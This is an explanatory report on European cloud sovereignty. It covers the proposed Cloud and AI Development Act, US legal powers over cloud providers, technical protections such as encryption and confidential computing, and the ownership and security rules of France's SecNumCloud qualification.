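# European cloud sovereignty certification and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

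## What is a sovereign cloud, and why does Europe want one?

A sovereign cloud is a cloud computing service that foreign governments and companies have limited or no ability to read, interrupt or control. The European Union has no agreed definition of the term. Some member states have written their own, most prominently France, whose cybersecurity agency runs the SecNumCloud qualification. A single EU-wide certificate, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), has been in preparation since 2019 but is still not in force. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a regulation called the Cloud and AI Development Act (the Act). The Act, which is not yet law, would sort cloud services into four grades of sovereignty and require public bodies to buy services that hold one.

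### Renting computers over a network

Cloud computing means renting computers instead of owning them. Customers use as much processing or storage as they need, for as long as they need it, on machines they share with other customers in a provider's data centre. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the Act, the share of EU companies buying cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025. Among large firms, it was over 80% in 2025.

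The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, divides cloud services into three classes, following ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. With an infrastructure service, the customer rents raw processing, storage or networking, typically as a virtual machine (a slice of a physical server that behaves like a whole computer), and installs everything on it from the operating system up. A platform service adds the provider's tools for building and running programs, and the customer brings only its own code. An application service is finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing tool. A customer that hands more of this over to the provider has less to manage but faces more work if it wants to leave.

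AI developers have strong reasons to rent computing capacity. Training a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, takes high-performance computers, and a company that bought its own would have to pay for them and maintain them even when it wasn't training a model. Running the finished model takes less computing power, and small models can run on an ordinary computer. Marcelin (2025) explains in *Cloud and AI development act* that the servers have to fit the size of the model and the number of requests, and since requests rise and fall, renting is convenient here too. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) reports that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was 43% higher than a year earlier and attributes the increase mainly to generative AI.

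The overlap also affects the legal definition of a cloud service. In the preamble to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), "cloud computing service" covers on-demand access to an AI system that a provider hosts and operates remotely. A ministry that uses a chatbot over the internet would therefore be using a cloud service under the Act. The definition includes the delivery of the AI system, but not the system itself or the model underneath it.

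### Four things that "sovereign" can mean

Digital sovereignty in the broad sense doesn't help much in judging a particular cloud service. The Commission's Joint Research Centre includes people's skills and competitive markets in it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. A customer choosing a provider needs to ask narrower questions: where the data is stored, who can read it, who can switch the service off, and who owns the provider and its technology.

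The data's location is the easiest to settle. A provider can promise in the contract to keep the files in Frankfurt or Paris, and an auditor can check. It is harder to establish who can read the files, because that includes the provider's own engineers, anyone who holds the encryption keys, and any government that can order the provider to hand data over. Encryption limits who can read the data if only the customer holds the key, but most software has to decrypt data before it can work on it.

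A provider can switch off a service by closing an account or stopping updates, either by choice or because its government has forbidden it to serve the customer. This is a risk to continuity rather than secrecy, because a ministry whose payroll runs on the service would be in trouble even if no outsider had ever seen its files. The law firm Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members steering the Act through the European Parliament, made this fear central when he presented his amendments in November 2026. He said that Europe's critical systems run on other people's technology and that "someone else can switch it off".

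Ownership matters for two reasons. First, it largely determines which governments can give the provider orders, and so affects the risk that a foreign government will read customers' data or have the service switched off. Second, it determines where the profits, research and skilled jobs end up, which is a matter of industrial policy and would be even if no foreign government ever issued an order. The European Commission pursues both aims in the Act and bases it on two treaty articles, one on the internal market (Article 114) and one on industrial competitiveness (Article 173(3)). Much of the later dispute is about which of these aims a given ownership rule really serves.

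Suppose a city tax office moves its records to the European Sovereign Cloud of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*, AWS stores the data only in Europe and keeps the service separate from its other regions. The service would therefore meet a requirement to keep data in Europe. But AWS belongs to an American company, and under the US CLOUD Act, American law enforcement can demand data that such companies hold, even outside the United States. AWS therefore cannot guarantee that American authorities won't read the tax records.

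European telecom companies that moved into cloud services mostly did so in partnership with American providers and became, in the European Commission's words, "de facto resellers". Their customers have contracts with a European-owned company but still depend on foreign technology.

The EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's own security think tank, similarly interpreted a demand for European headquarters and majority European ownership in its writing on the certification dispute. It took the demand as recognition that keeping data in the EU does too little to protect it from foreign intelligence services (EUISS, 2025). Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, was more accommodating. In his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, he described solutions whose infrastructure is not fully European as Europe's "second-best available option today" (quoted in Marcelin).

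### What the market figures measure

To support its case, the European Commission notes that EU providers' market share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. It adds that three non-EU hyperscalers, the very large providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over 70% of the European market.

Both figures closely match a series that the market research firm Synergy Research Group published in *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The series covers revenue from infrastructure services, platform services and hosted private clouds (systems that a provider runs for one customer alone). It does not list applications, so it probably leaves out the online office software that civil servants use. It includes the United Kingdom, one of the region's two largest markets along with Germany, so the Commission is slightly imprecise when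 it refers to the EU market. Revenue is classified by the provider's nationality, so sales from an American company's data centre in Dublin count as American.

Other estimates differ by a few points. The Draghi report, for instance, gives the three hyperscalers 65%. More seriously, revenue share is a poor measure of exposure. Netflix runs its core cloud infrastructure entirely on AWS, and its bills count toward the total in the same way as those of a hospital or a tax authority. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show how much of Europe's sensitive public data American companies hold.

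European providers' cloud revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, while the European market grew sixfold to €61 billion, according to Synergy Research Group. The market is also concentrated worldwide, with the same three companies taking 67% of spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Europe's position differs because all three answer to a foreign government, and the two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each hold 2% of the European market.

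The European Commission attributes the American lead in cloud services partly to timing and public money. Commercial cloud services took off in the United States from about 2008, and in 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency gave AWS a contract worth $600 million. Further large government contracts followed, giving providers steady revenue and a reason to build especially secure services. By the time European demand arrived, the American providers had broader catalogues and far more capital. In 2020 alone, AWS, Microsoft and Google invested around €12 billion in European infrastructure. Customers liked getting everything from one supplier, and fees for moving data out and proprietary formats then made it expensive to leave. If that history is right, public buyers helped to create the American lead, which may explain why the Commission now wants to use European public buyers to reduce it. John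 Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, doubts that anyone can catch up. American providers were spending some €10 billion a quarter on European facilities in 2025, which he called "an impossible hill to climb" for challengers.

### Certificates, tenders and legal duties

A government that wants sovereign cloud services can use certification, purchasing conditions or legal duties, in increasing order of strength. In certification, an assessor confirms that a service meets a published list of requirements, but providers decide whether to apply and customers are free to ignore the result. A buyer can also set a purchasing condition in its own tender, and a provider that doesn't meet it loses only that contract. The Commission took this approach when it bought cloud services for the EU institutions, and in April 2026 it picked four consortia made up mostly of European providers, according to a German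 trade press report, Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026). A legal duty removes the buyer's choice by restricting what a whole class of buyers may purchase.

Under the Act, providers could choose to apply for recognition at one of the four Union assurance levels, but public bodies could buy only recognised services. These services would need to meet at least the lowest level, or a higher one where a risk assessment found that public order was at stake. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the weaker alternatives considered, including a purely voluntary framework, and explains that the mandatory version offered the best balance of costs and benefits.

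The European Commission holds that certification under existing cybersecurity law can test technical security but is unsuited to broader questions, such as which country's courts can compel the provider. SAP disagreed, telling the Commission that existing EU-certified infrastructure was sufficient. According to Marcelin, SAP gave EUCS as its example. That EU certificate is still unfinished, and no provider can yet obtain it.

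ENISA drafts European certification schemes, but only the Commission can bring one into force, through an implementing regulation. National cybersecurity agencies, such as ANSSI in France and the BSI in Germany, advise their governments on security and publish technical requirements. Some of them also assess cloud services against their own criteria, so national schemes could go ahead while the European one stalled.

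### How the Act would become law

The Commission proposes EU legislation, but the European Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text under the ordinary legislative procedure. Citizens elect the Parliament, while the Council is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. Each institution prepares its own amendments, and their negotiators then seek a compromise with the Commission's help. Because the Act is a regulation, once adopted it would apply directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to turn it into national law.

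By early December 2026 neither the Parliament nor the Council had settled its position. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that two parliamentary committees, one for industry and one for the internal market, share the file, and that each has appointed a rapporteur, the member who drafts its amendments. The rapporteurs, Van Lanschot and Diego Solier, presented a joint draft on 11 November, which does not bind the Parliament. In the Council, telecommunications ministers agreed a common position on a satellite regulation on 1 December but only took note of a progress report on the Act, according to *Ministerstvo*, from the Slovak news agency TASR. After that meeting Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said ministers clearly agreed on the need to reduce Europe's dependence, as Infostart's *Uniós biztos*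 (2026) reports.

### From the Cybersecurity Act to the proposal

- June 2019: The Cybersecurity Act enters into force and allows the EU to set up common certification schemes. ENISA begins work on the cloud scheme in the same year.
- September 2024: Draghi publishes his report and calls for Europe to regain control over data and cloud services. Later that year Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gives Virkkunen the task of preparing the Act.
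- 9 April 2025: The Commission opens a public consultation, which closes on 3 July by the dates in Digital Policy Alert. It receives 436 responses, 243 to a questionnaire and 193 to a call for evidence.
- October 2025: The Commission launches the tender for its own sovereign cloud services, and the heads of state and government ask it for an ambitious proposal.
- 5 December 2025: The Council calls for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in the future Act.
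- 8 May 2026: The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gives a positive opinion and requests further improvements.
- 3 June 2026: The Commission presents the Act as COM(2026) 502.

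## What can a foreign government make a cloud provider do?

A government with legal power over a cloud provider can order it to hand over a customer's data or forbid it to serve the customer. European governments worry mostly about the United States, because American companies hold most of the European cloud market. Separate American laws cover criminal evidence, foreign intelligence and sanctions, and a defence that works against one may not work against the others.

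### A warrant under the CLOUD Act

Suppose American investigators suspect a businessman of laundering money through companies in the city, and want his file from the city tax office that keeps its records with AWS in Europe. They must persuade an independent judge, in a sworn statement, that there is probable cause to believe a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant must also describe the data they want, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). Lesser orders are enough for some records about an account, such as the subscriber's name. The department advises prosecutors to approach the organisation itself first, if that is practical and won't compromise the investigation. Otherwise they serve the warrant on the provider.

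This power predates the CLOUD Act and comes from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which left open whether a warrant could reach servers abroad. In a drugs case, Microsoft refused to produce emails from a server in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the 1986 law didn't oblige it to. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. Under section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. This test replaces one based on the data's location (Swire, 2020, *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*).

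A company can control data without physically possessing it. The U.S. Department of Justice relies on the official explanation of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, under which a company controls data if it can freely arrange to have it produced from inside the country making the demand. If AWS engineers in Seattle can retrieve the tax office's files, it doesn't matter that the disks are in Germany. The case is harder if only the staff of a German subsidiary can reach the files. The department calls this a question of fact and offers subsidiaries no exemption. In civil cases, American courts have disagreed about whether control requires a legal right to obtain documents or only the practical ability, and a parent that wholly owns its subsidiary may well have both.

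A European-owned provider can also be subject to American court orders. The court needs jurisdiction over the company, but a foreign company can come under it by directing enough of its business at the United States. For a French provider with American offices and customers, the outcome would depend on the facts of its case.

A provider that objects can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act added a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, which the provider must use within 14 days. It is available when the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government can qualify only if it has an executive agreement with the United States on access to data. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the EU, which opened negotiations in 2019, still had none in 2025.

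Without an agreement, AWS would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which the court weighs the interests of both countries. The U.S. Department of Justice expects courts to do this, and says prosecutors may avoid the conflict by narrowing the request or by asking the European government for help under a treaty. AWS could tell the tax office about the warrant unless a judge had forbidden it. Department policy generally limits such orders to a year.

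### Surveillance under section 702

An intelligence agency doesn't have to suspect anyone of a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compel service providers to help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification containing the procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. If the court approves, the authorisation lasts up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets themselves, without asking the court about each one, and direct providers to assist.

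The targets number in the hundreds of thousands each year, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a public radio report. They could plausibly include a trade negotiator in a foreign ministry, but are unlikely to include a clerk in the tax office. In April 2024 Congress also expanded the group of companies that must help, adding service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That wording might cover a company that runs a data centre but never handles its customers' files.

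Providers can challenge a directive before the same court, which has 30 days to decide. If they refuse to comply, they risk a fine of $250,000 a day. The customer takes no part in this process and normally never learns of it.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension, but collection under it continues. Existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, and the court had approved a new certification on 17 March, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 2027. Providers are still bound by the directives and still protected from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2008 the court took the same view of directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, reports that Jay Clayton,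 the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from a community news site, reports that Congress had not restored the section by early December. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

Europeans would gain little from the main reform Congress is debating, which would require agents to get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans. The court's March ruling, which the government has kept secret, also faulted the way the FBI searched for Americans' messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Neither the warrant requirement nor the ruling would limit the targeting of Europeans.

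If Congress does nothing, from March 2027 the US government will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. This would protect ordinary European citizens much better, but it would help European ministries less because the statute counts foreign governments and their components as foreign powers.

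### The conflict with European law

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, European authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, the American prosecutor asks the European government to obtain the data under its own law and pass it on, whereas a warrant served directly on AWS bypasses that government.

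The article allows some direct disclosures, because it leaves room for the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, considers that a provider needs both a lawful basis for disclosing the data and a valid ground for the transfer. Some transfer grounds are narrow exceptions, such as important reasons of public interest recognised in EU or national law. A provider that discloses data without meeting both requirements risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but an American judge can hold it in contempt if it refuses to disclose. In the findings it attached to the CLOUD Act, printed with the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), Congress acknowledged that providers may face conflicting legal obligations and pointed to international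 agreements as the remedy.

Article 48 therefore gives AWS an argument to make in an American court, but it can't stop that court from enforcing the warrant. It also covers only personal data. Non-personal data, such as the plans of a power grid, falls under the EU's Data Act, which since September 2025 has required cloud providers to take measures against unlawful foreign government access to such data held in the EU.

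The EU-US Data Privacy Framework separately governs whether European companies may send personal data to the United States. In 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies which sign up to the framework protect such data adequately, and more than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements because American surveillance didn't meet EU standards for privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. The new framework added a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints about American intelligence agencies.

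Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court wasn't independent and that the agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The court dismissed his case in September 2025, and his appeal to the Court of Justice is pending. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that because Latombe sued directly instead of through a national court, he also had to show that the framework directly affected him. The judges could reject the appeal on that point alone, without deciding whether the framework is lawful. The General Court judged the framework by the facts of 2023, before the Trump administration removed three members of the board that oversees American intelligence agencies' respect for privacy. The removals, in January 2025, left the board without a quorum.

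In June 2026, the US Supreme Court gave critics of the framework another argument. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it upheld the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' promises under the framework. noyb is the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, whose cases brought down both earlier frameworks. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) says that the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times and that EU treaty law requires independent oversight. It adds that the review court's independence rests on an executive order that the president can change at any time.

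The Commission disagrees. Its official Louisa Klingvall said in November that the judgment mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Her distinction is fair as far as the FTC goes, but it doesn't answer noyb's point about the review court. Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July but had not filed it by mid-November (Rath, 2026, *Datentransfers in die USA*).

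Whoever wins, the American government's powers stay the same, and AWS must still obey a warrant even if the framework survives. If the framework falls, companies could turn to other legal tools, such as standard contractual clauses, but would then have to assess American surveillance law themselves.

### Orders to stop serving a customer

Unlike a warrant, sanctions can force a provider to cut off a customer's service. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the US president can declare an emergency and forbid Americans and American companies to deal with the people and organisations he names. No judge has to approve the list first. A company that ignores the ban faces heavy fines and possible criminal charges, though the Treasury can license exceptions.

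In February 2025, after the International Criminal Court in The Hague had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, President Trump authorised sanctions against the court's officials and named its British prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

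The two versions conflict less than the headlines suggested. In both, one man lost his account because of American sanctions, but the court as a whole kept its service. Microsoft's wording left it unclear which organisation had closed the account. The court then decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German state, and confirmed the decision in the autumn of 2025.

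A clearer case of a company losing its service is Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, which the EU sanctioned in July 2025. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services within days, then restored them after the company went to court in Delhi. The episode suggests that a large provider unsure how far sanctions reach may cut off service before working out its obligations.

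Export controls work more slowly than sanctions. The US Commerce Department can require a licence before chips, software or technical know-how leave the country, and can refuse to grant one. It has traditionally not treated remote use of a computer as an export, so these rules threaten a cloud customer less directly. But a refusal would affect a European provider that runs American software on American chips once it needed replacement parts or a security update.

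Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. The promise has some value because a court could suspend a badly founded order, but the promise can't oblige Microsoft to disobey a valid one.

### What the technical defences stop

The defences that providers offer were designed mostly against people reading the data. Few of them help to keep a service running.

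| Defence | CLOUD Act warrant for content | Section 702 directive | Order to stop service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in the EU | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Customer encrypts before upload and keeps the key | Protects content | Protects content | No protection |
| Customer keeps the key, provider processes the data | Protects stored files | Weak while data is in use | No protection |
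| Confidential computing | Strong, not absolute | Uncertain | No protection |
| EU subsidiary of an American group | Depends on control | Depends on control | Unreliable |
| European-owned operator of American software | Usually protects | Usually protects | Buys time |

Many services encrypt files with a key that the provider manages. This protects the files if someone steals a disk, but not against a warrant, because the provider can decrypt them. If the tax office encrypts its files before uploading them and never shares the key, AWS can hand over only scrambled data. The U.S. Department of Justice confirms that the CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make a provider decrypt data. AWS would still have records of who logged in, when, from where and how much they stored, and would have to disclose them on a valid demand.

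Encrypting files before upload suits backups and archives, but not work that generally needs readable data, such as searching the files, calculating a tax bill or running them through a chatbot. A common compromise is for the customer to keep the key on its own equipment, where the provider's software requests it each time a user opens a file. The customer can refuse later requests, but the data is readable in the provider's memory while the software works on it. This exposure matters because under section 702 the government could demand a provider's assistance as well as its stored files. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board concluded that it could not envisage an effective technical measure for cases where a cloud provider needs unencrypted data and the foreign government's powers go beyond what EU law accepts.

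Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts part of the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the provider's administrators and operating system can't read it. Before sending any data, the customer's computer asks the chip for a signed report of the software it has loaded. If the report matches what the customer expects, the customer releases the decryption key to the protected area. If AWS were then served with a warrant, it would have nothing readable to hand over, even while the data was being processed. The provider would also be unable to monitor AI work for a European authority.

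The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, usually Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all of them American, to design the protection properly and guard the keys behind the signed reports. In 2025 researchers broke several versions of the protection by placing an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. One attack, TEE.fail, extracted the keys used to sign the reports. This requires physical access to the server, which most hackers lack but the cloud provider's technicians have. No published case shows an American court ordering a provider to attack its own machines in this way, and whether one could is unsettled. The protection is probably enough for ordinary criminal cases, but a ministry that fears a determined intelligence agency has less reason to rely on it.

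Running a cloud service through a European company can help if that company is independent of the American provider. AWS runs its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries with staff in the EU, which may limit what its American engineers can access, but Amazon still owns the subsidiaries. Most American sanctions programmes don't bind a subsidiary incorporated abroad, but they bar its American parent from helping it serve a sanctioned customer. Bleu, which the French companies Orange and Capgemini own, goes further by running Microsoft's software as its own business, so Microsoft doesn't hold the data and can't close a customer's account. The ownership caps in France's SecNumCloud rules are meant to achieve this kind of separation. Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates, and without them it could keep running for a while, but with growing security holes.

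### Is the risk overstated?

In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry into public procurement under oath that he couldn't guarantee the American government would never obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft without France's agreement. He added that it had never done so. Critics of American providers have quoted the first statement ever since, but the second deserves attention too.

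AWS states that, since it began reporting the number in 2020, no request has led it to disclose to the American government any content that a business or public body stored outside the United States. Defenders of the providers also point out that the CLOUD Act's power to demand data stored abroad is common. The Budapest Convention requires its members to be able to demand data that companies in their territory control, and the U.S. Department of Justice lists France, Belgium, Ireland and Spain among the countries that claim this power over data stored abroad. The EU's own e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets a prosecutor in one member state order a provider active in the EU to produce data wherever it is stored. European providers can also face foreign demands. In September 2025 a judge in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give Canadian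 police data from servers in France, Britain and Australia.

This account is persuasive for criminal investigations. A European hospital or tax office is much more likely to lose data to thieves than to an American prosecutor. But the figures can't show how often intelligence agencies demand data, because American law lets companies publish national security demands only in broad bands. A provider that reports between 0 and 249 demands may have received none or two hundred. AWS's count of zero might therefore reassure a hospital, but it can't reassure a defence ministry in the same way.

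There is even less evidence on shutdowns. The US government has not ordered an American provider to cut off a European government, so no rate can be calculated. Khan's case involved one named official, and the president sanctioned him under existing law.

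## What do France's SecNumCloud and other national schemes require?

SecNumCloud is a French government qualification for cloud services that combines a strict security audit with limits on foreign ownership and access. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, awards it to individual services, so a provider can sell both qualified and unqualified ones. Applying is voluntary for providers, but since August 2026 French state bodies that entrust their most sensitive data to a private cloud provider have had to use a qualified service. Germany, Spain and Italy also check the security of cloud services, but their established schemes don't cap foreign shareholdings.

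ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets out the requirements. The agency published a first draft in July 2014 and a first applicable version in December 2016. The current version, 3.2, dates from March 2022 and mainly adds rules on protection against non-EU law.

### The security controls

Most of the document deals with ordinary security. It follows the structure of ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and adds further requirements. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud, premier bilan 10 ans après la sortie du référentiel de sécurité* (2026) puts the total at 263 requirements and 1,200 checks. A provider chooses which kind of service to submit, such as infrastructure or finished applications, and must meet every requirement that applies to that service.

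A qualified provider must keep an inventory of every machine and program behind the service, including each machine's location and owner, and a map of the permitted network connections. Its administrators must use more than a password to log in and work through interfaces that are unreachable from the public internet. The provider must also separate its customers from one another, monitor its connections to outside networks for intrusions and keep an offline copy of its configuration.

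Other rules make it easier for the customer to leave. The provider must hand back the data in a documented format, then give 21 days' notice before securely erasing its own copy. If the service loses its qualification, the customer can end the contract without penalty.

These controls don't prevent the provider from reading the data. ANSSI warns that SecNumCloud offers contractual commitments against this but no strong technical guarantee, and advises customers who want one to encrypt the data themselves. Vincent Strubel, the agency's director general, explained the reasoning under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Encryption doesn't keep out a provider that has to process the data, and Strubel thinks confidential computing isn't reliable enough or widely usable enough to remove the need to trust the provider. SecNumCloud therefore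 relies on the provider to protect the data from everyone else, and requires the provider to be European.

### Who may own the provider

The provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment must all be in an EU member state. A single shareholder based outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together at most 39%. The German subsidiaries that run AWS's European Sovereign Cloud could meet the location requirement, but they would fail the shareholding limits.

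Suppose a French cloud company sells 20% of its shares to an American fund and 19% to a Japanese manufacturer, while European investors own the rest. Each share carries one vote. The company passes because neither foreign stake exceeds 24% and their total does not exceed 39%. If the manufacturer bought one more percentage point, the total would reach 40% and the company would fail. It would also fail if the American fund were its only foreign shareholder but held 25%, even though Europeans would own three-quarters of the company. A British or Swiss investor counts the same as an American one.

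An investor's voting rights can exceed the cap even when its shareholding doesn't, because French companies often give double votes to long-term shareholders. If the American fund held 20 of 100 shares and only its shares carried double votes, it would have 40 of 120 votes, or 33%, and the company would not qualify. Holding the shares through an Irish company wouldn't change this, because the caps also cover indirect holdings.

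The rule is looser for publicly listed companies. For them, the caps count only non-EU shareholders required to declare their stakes under French company law, which sets the first threshold at 5%. Dozens of American pension funds with 1% or 2% each could therefore own a large part of a listed provider without affecting its qualification, though they would have little chance of directing it.

A minority shareholder can also gain influence through a contract or the company's statutes, so SecNumCloud bars non-EU shareholders, alone or together, from using either to hold a veto or appoint the majority of the provider's board or management. ANSSI doesn't explain how it chose the 24% and 39% limits, but 39% is just below a threshold in French company law. A shareholder with more than 40% of the votes is presumed to control a company if no other shareholder holds more.

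Strubel says the location and ownership rules are the only known way to address the risk from non-EU law, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance ou « d'obéissance » ?*. He also denies that SecNumCloud is a tool of industrial policy. The ownership caps fit the CLOUD Act's test of control fairly well, since a shareholder with 24% and no veto will rarely control the provider's files.

The ownership limits are still an approximate test. A Swiss pension fund with a passive 25% stake would disqualify a provider without posing much risk to anyone's data. A wholly French provider with a large American business could pass, although American courts might have jurisdiction over it. SecNumCloud addresses this second risk by requiring the provider to list the remaining risks from non-EU laws that allow customers' data to be collected without their consent, and to give customers its assessment of their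 exposure on request.

### Staff and suppliers outside the EU

Providers must store and process customers' data in the EU, and their staff must administer and monitor the service from there. Everyone involved in delivering the service undergoes a background check, which is stricter for administrators who could give themselves extra access or erase records of their actions. LeMagIT reports that employees must also be EU nationals, but ANSSI's chapter on personnel does not include this requirement.

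Technical support may come from outside the EU. If a ministry's database fails and the only available specialist is in India, the ministry must agree before she can see its data. She must have passed the background check, and she must connect through a secure gateway while another vetted person watches in real time and can block what she does. The provider logs the session and removes her access when she finishes.

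The rules for suppliers are stricter. A provider's supplier that is based outside the EU or under non-EU control must have no technical means of obtaining the data in the service. This covers customers' files as well as the logs, user identities and access settings that remain exposed when the files are encrypted.

A provider that uses a foreign supplier must also be able to keep the service running independently, unless the supplier has its own SecNumCloud qualification. ANSSI accepts either the provider's own skills or services available from at least two other companies. The provider has a month to tell its customers about any change in ownership, organisation or technology that could affect compliance with any of these rules.

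### Getting and keeping the qualification

An application passes through four milestones, which ANSSI numbers J0 to J3. At J0, the agency accepts the application. At J1, it approves the evaluation plan that the provider has drawn up with an authorised assessment body, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : NumSpot valide le jalon J1 pour cinq services PaaS*. The assessors then examine the service on site, and the agency accepts their work at J2 and makes its decision at J3. *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by the assessment body LSTI, describes a grid of minimum checks for each requirement, to which the assessors can add their own.

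The qualification lasts three years, and assessors re-examine a third of the service each year. If the provider makes a change that could endanger security, it has to commission a separate independent review.

A service built on another company's qualified platform must still be examined itself. NumSpot, backed by a French public bank and three companies, runs on Outscale infrastructure that was already qualified, but ANSSI still had to assess NumSpot's own service, which qualified on 1 September 2026. Clubic's *Cocorico, le même jour qu'OVHcloud, Numspot qualifie son cloud IaaS SecNumCloud* counts NumSpot as the seventh provider with qualified infrastructure.

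SecNumCloud qualification usually takes two to three years. Oodrive, the first company to qualify, needed almost three. Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* reports that Free Pro, a business telecom operator, announced its application in January 2024 and expected to finish in 18 to 24 months, but took nearly 35. Its qualification on 1 December 2026 brought the number of qualified providers to just under 15, up from 11 in July. The number of qualified services is higher because some providers have more than one.

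One of these services, Orange Business's second qualified offer, is built partly for AI. It includes dedicated graphics processors for training and running models, on machines physically isolated for each customer, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Business obtient une seconde qualification SecNumCloud pour Cloud Avenue* (2026). Renan Choyer, an ANSSI official, told a conference in July that AI systems are hard to reconcile with strict separation between systems, and that several companies had applied with technical proposals for doing so.

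There is less evidence on cost. LeMagIT reports that qualified providers generally charge 30% more than the market, but doesn't identify the services it compared. The process also slows providers down. Stéphane Gomez, security director of Scaleway, a French provider still seeking the qualification, said the procedure was hard to reconcile with his company's plan to open six to ten data-centre zones a year. Choyer replied that some applicants were meeting the security requirements by automating as much as possible.

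Public demand is growing from a small base. French public bodies ordered €84 million of cloud services in 2025 and €52 million in the first half of 2026 through the public cloud catalogue of UGAP, the state's central purchasing body. French providers received about 70% of sales. The catalogue also includes American providers and services without SecNumCloud qualification, so these figures overstate the market for SecNumCloud.

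### When French public bodies must use it

The French government has favoured cloud services for new state computing projects since 2021, under a policy called "cloud at the centre". Ministries could use one of two state-run clouds, Nubo and Pi, or buy from a company. If they bought from a company, they had to put particularly sensitive data on a service with SecNumCloud or an equivalent European qualification. The prime minister set the policy in a circular, which is an instruction to the administration rather than a law.

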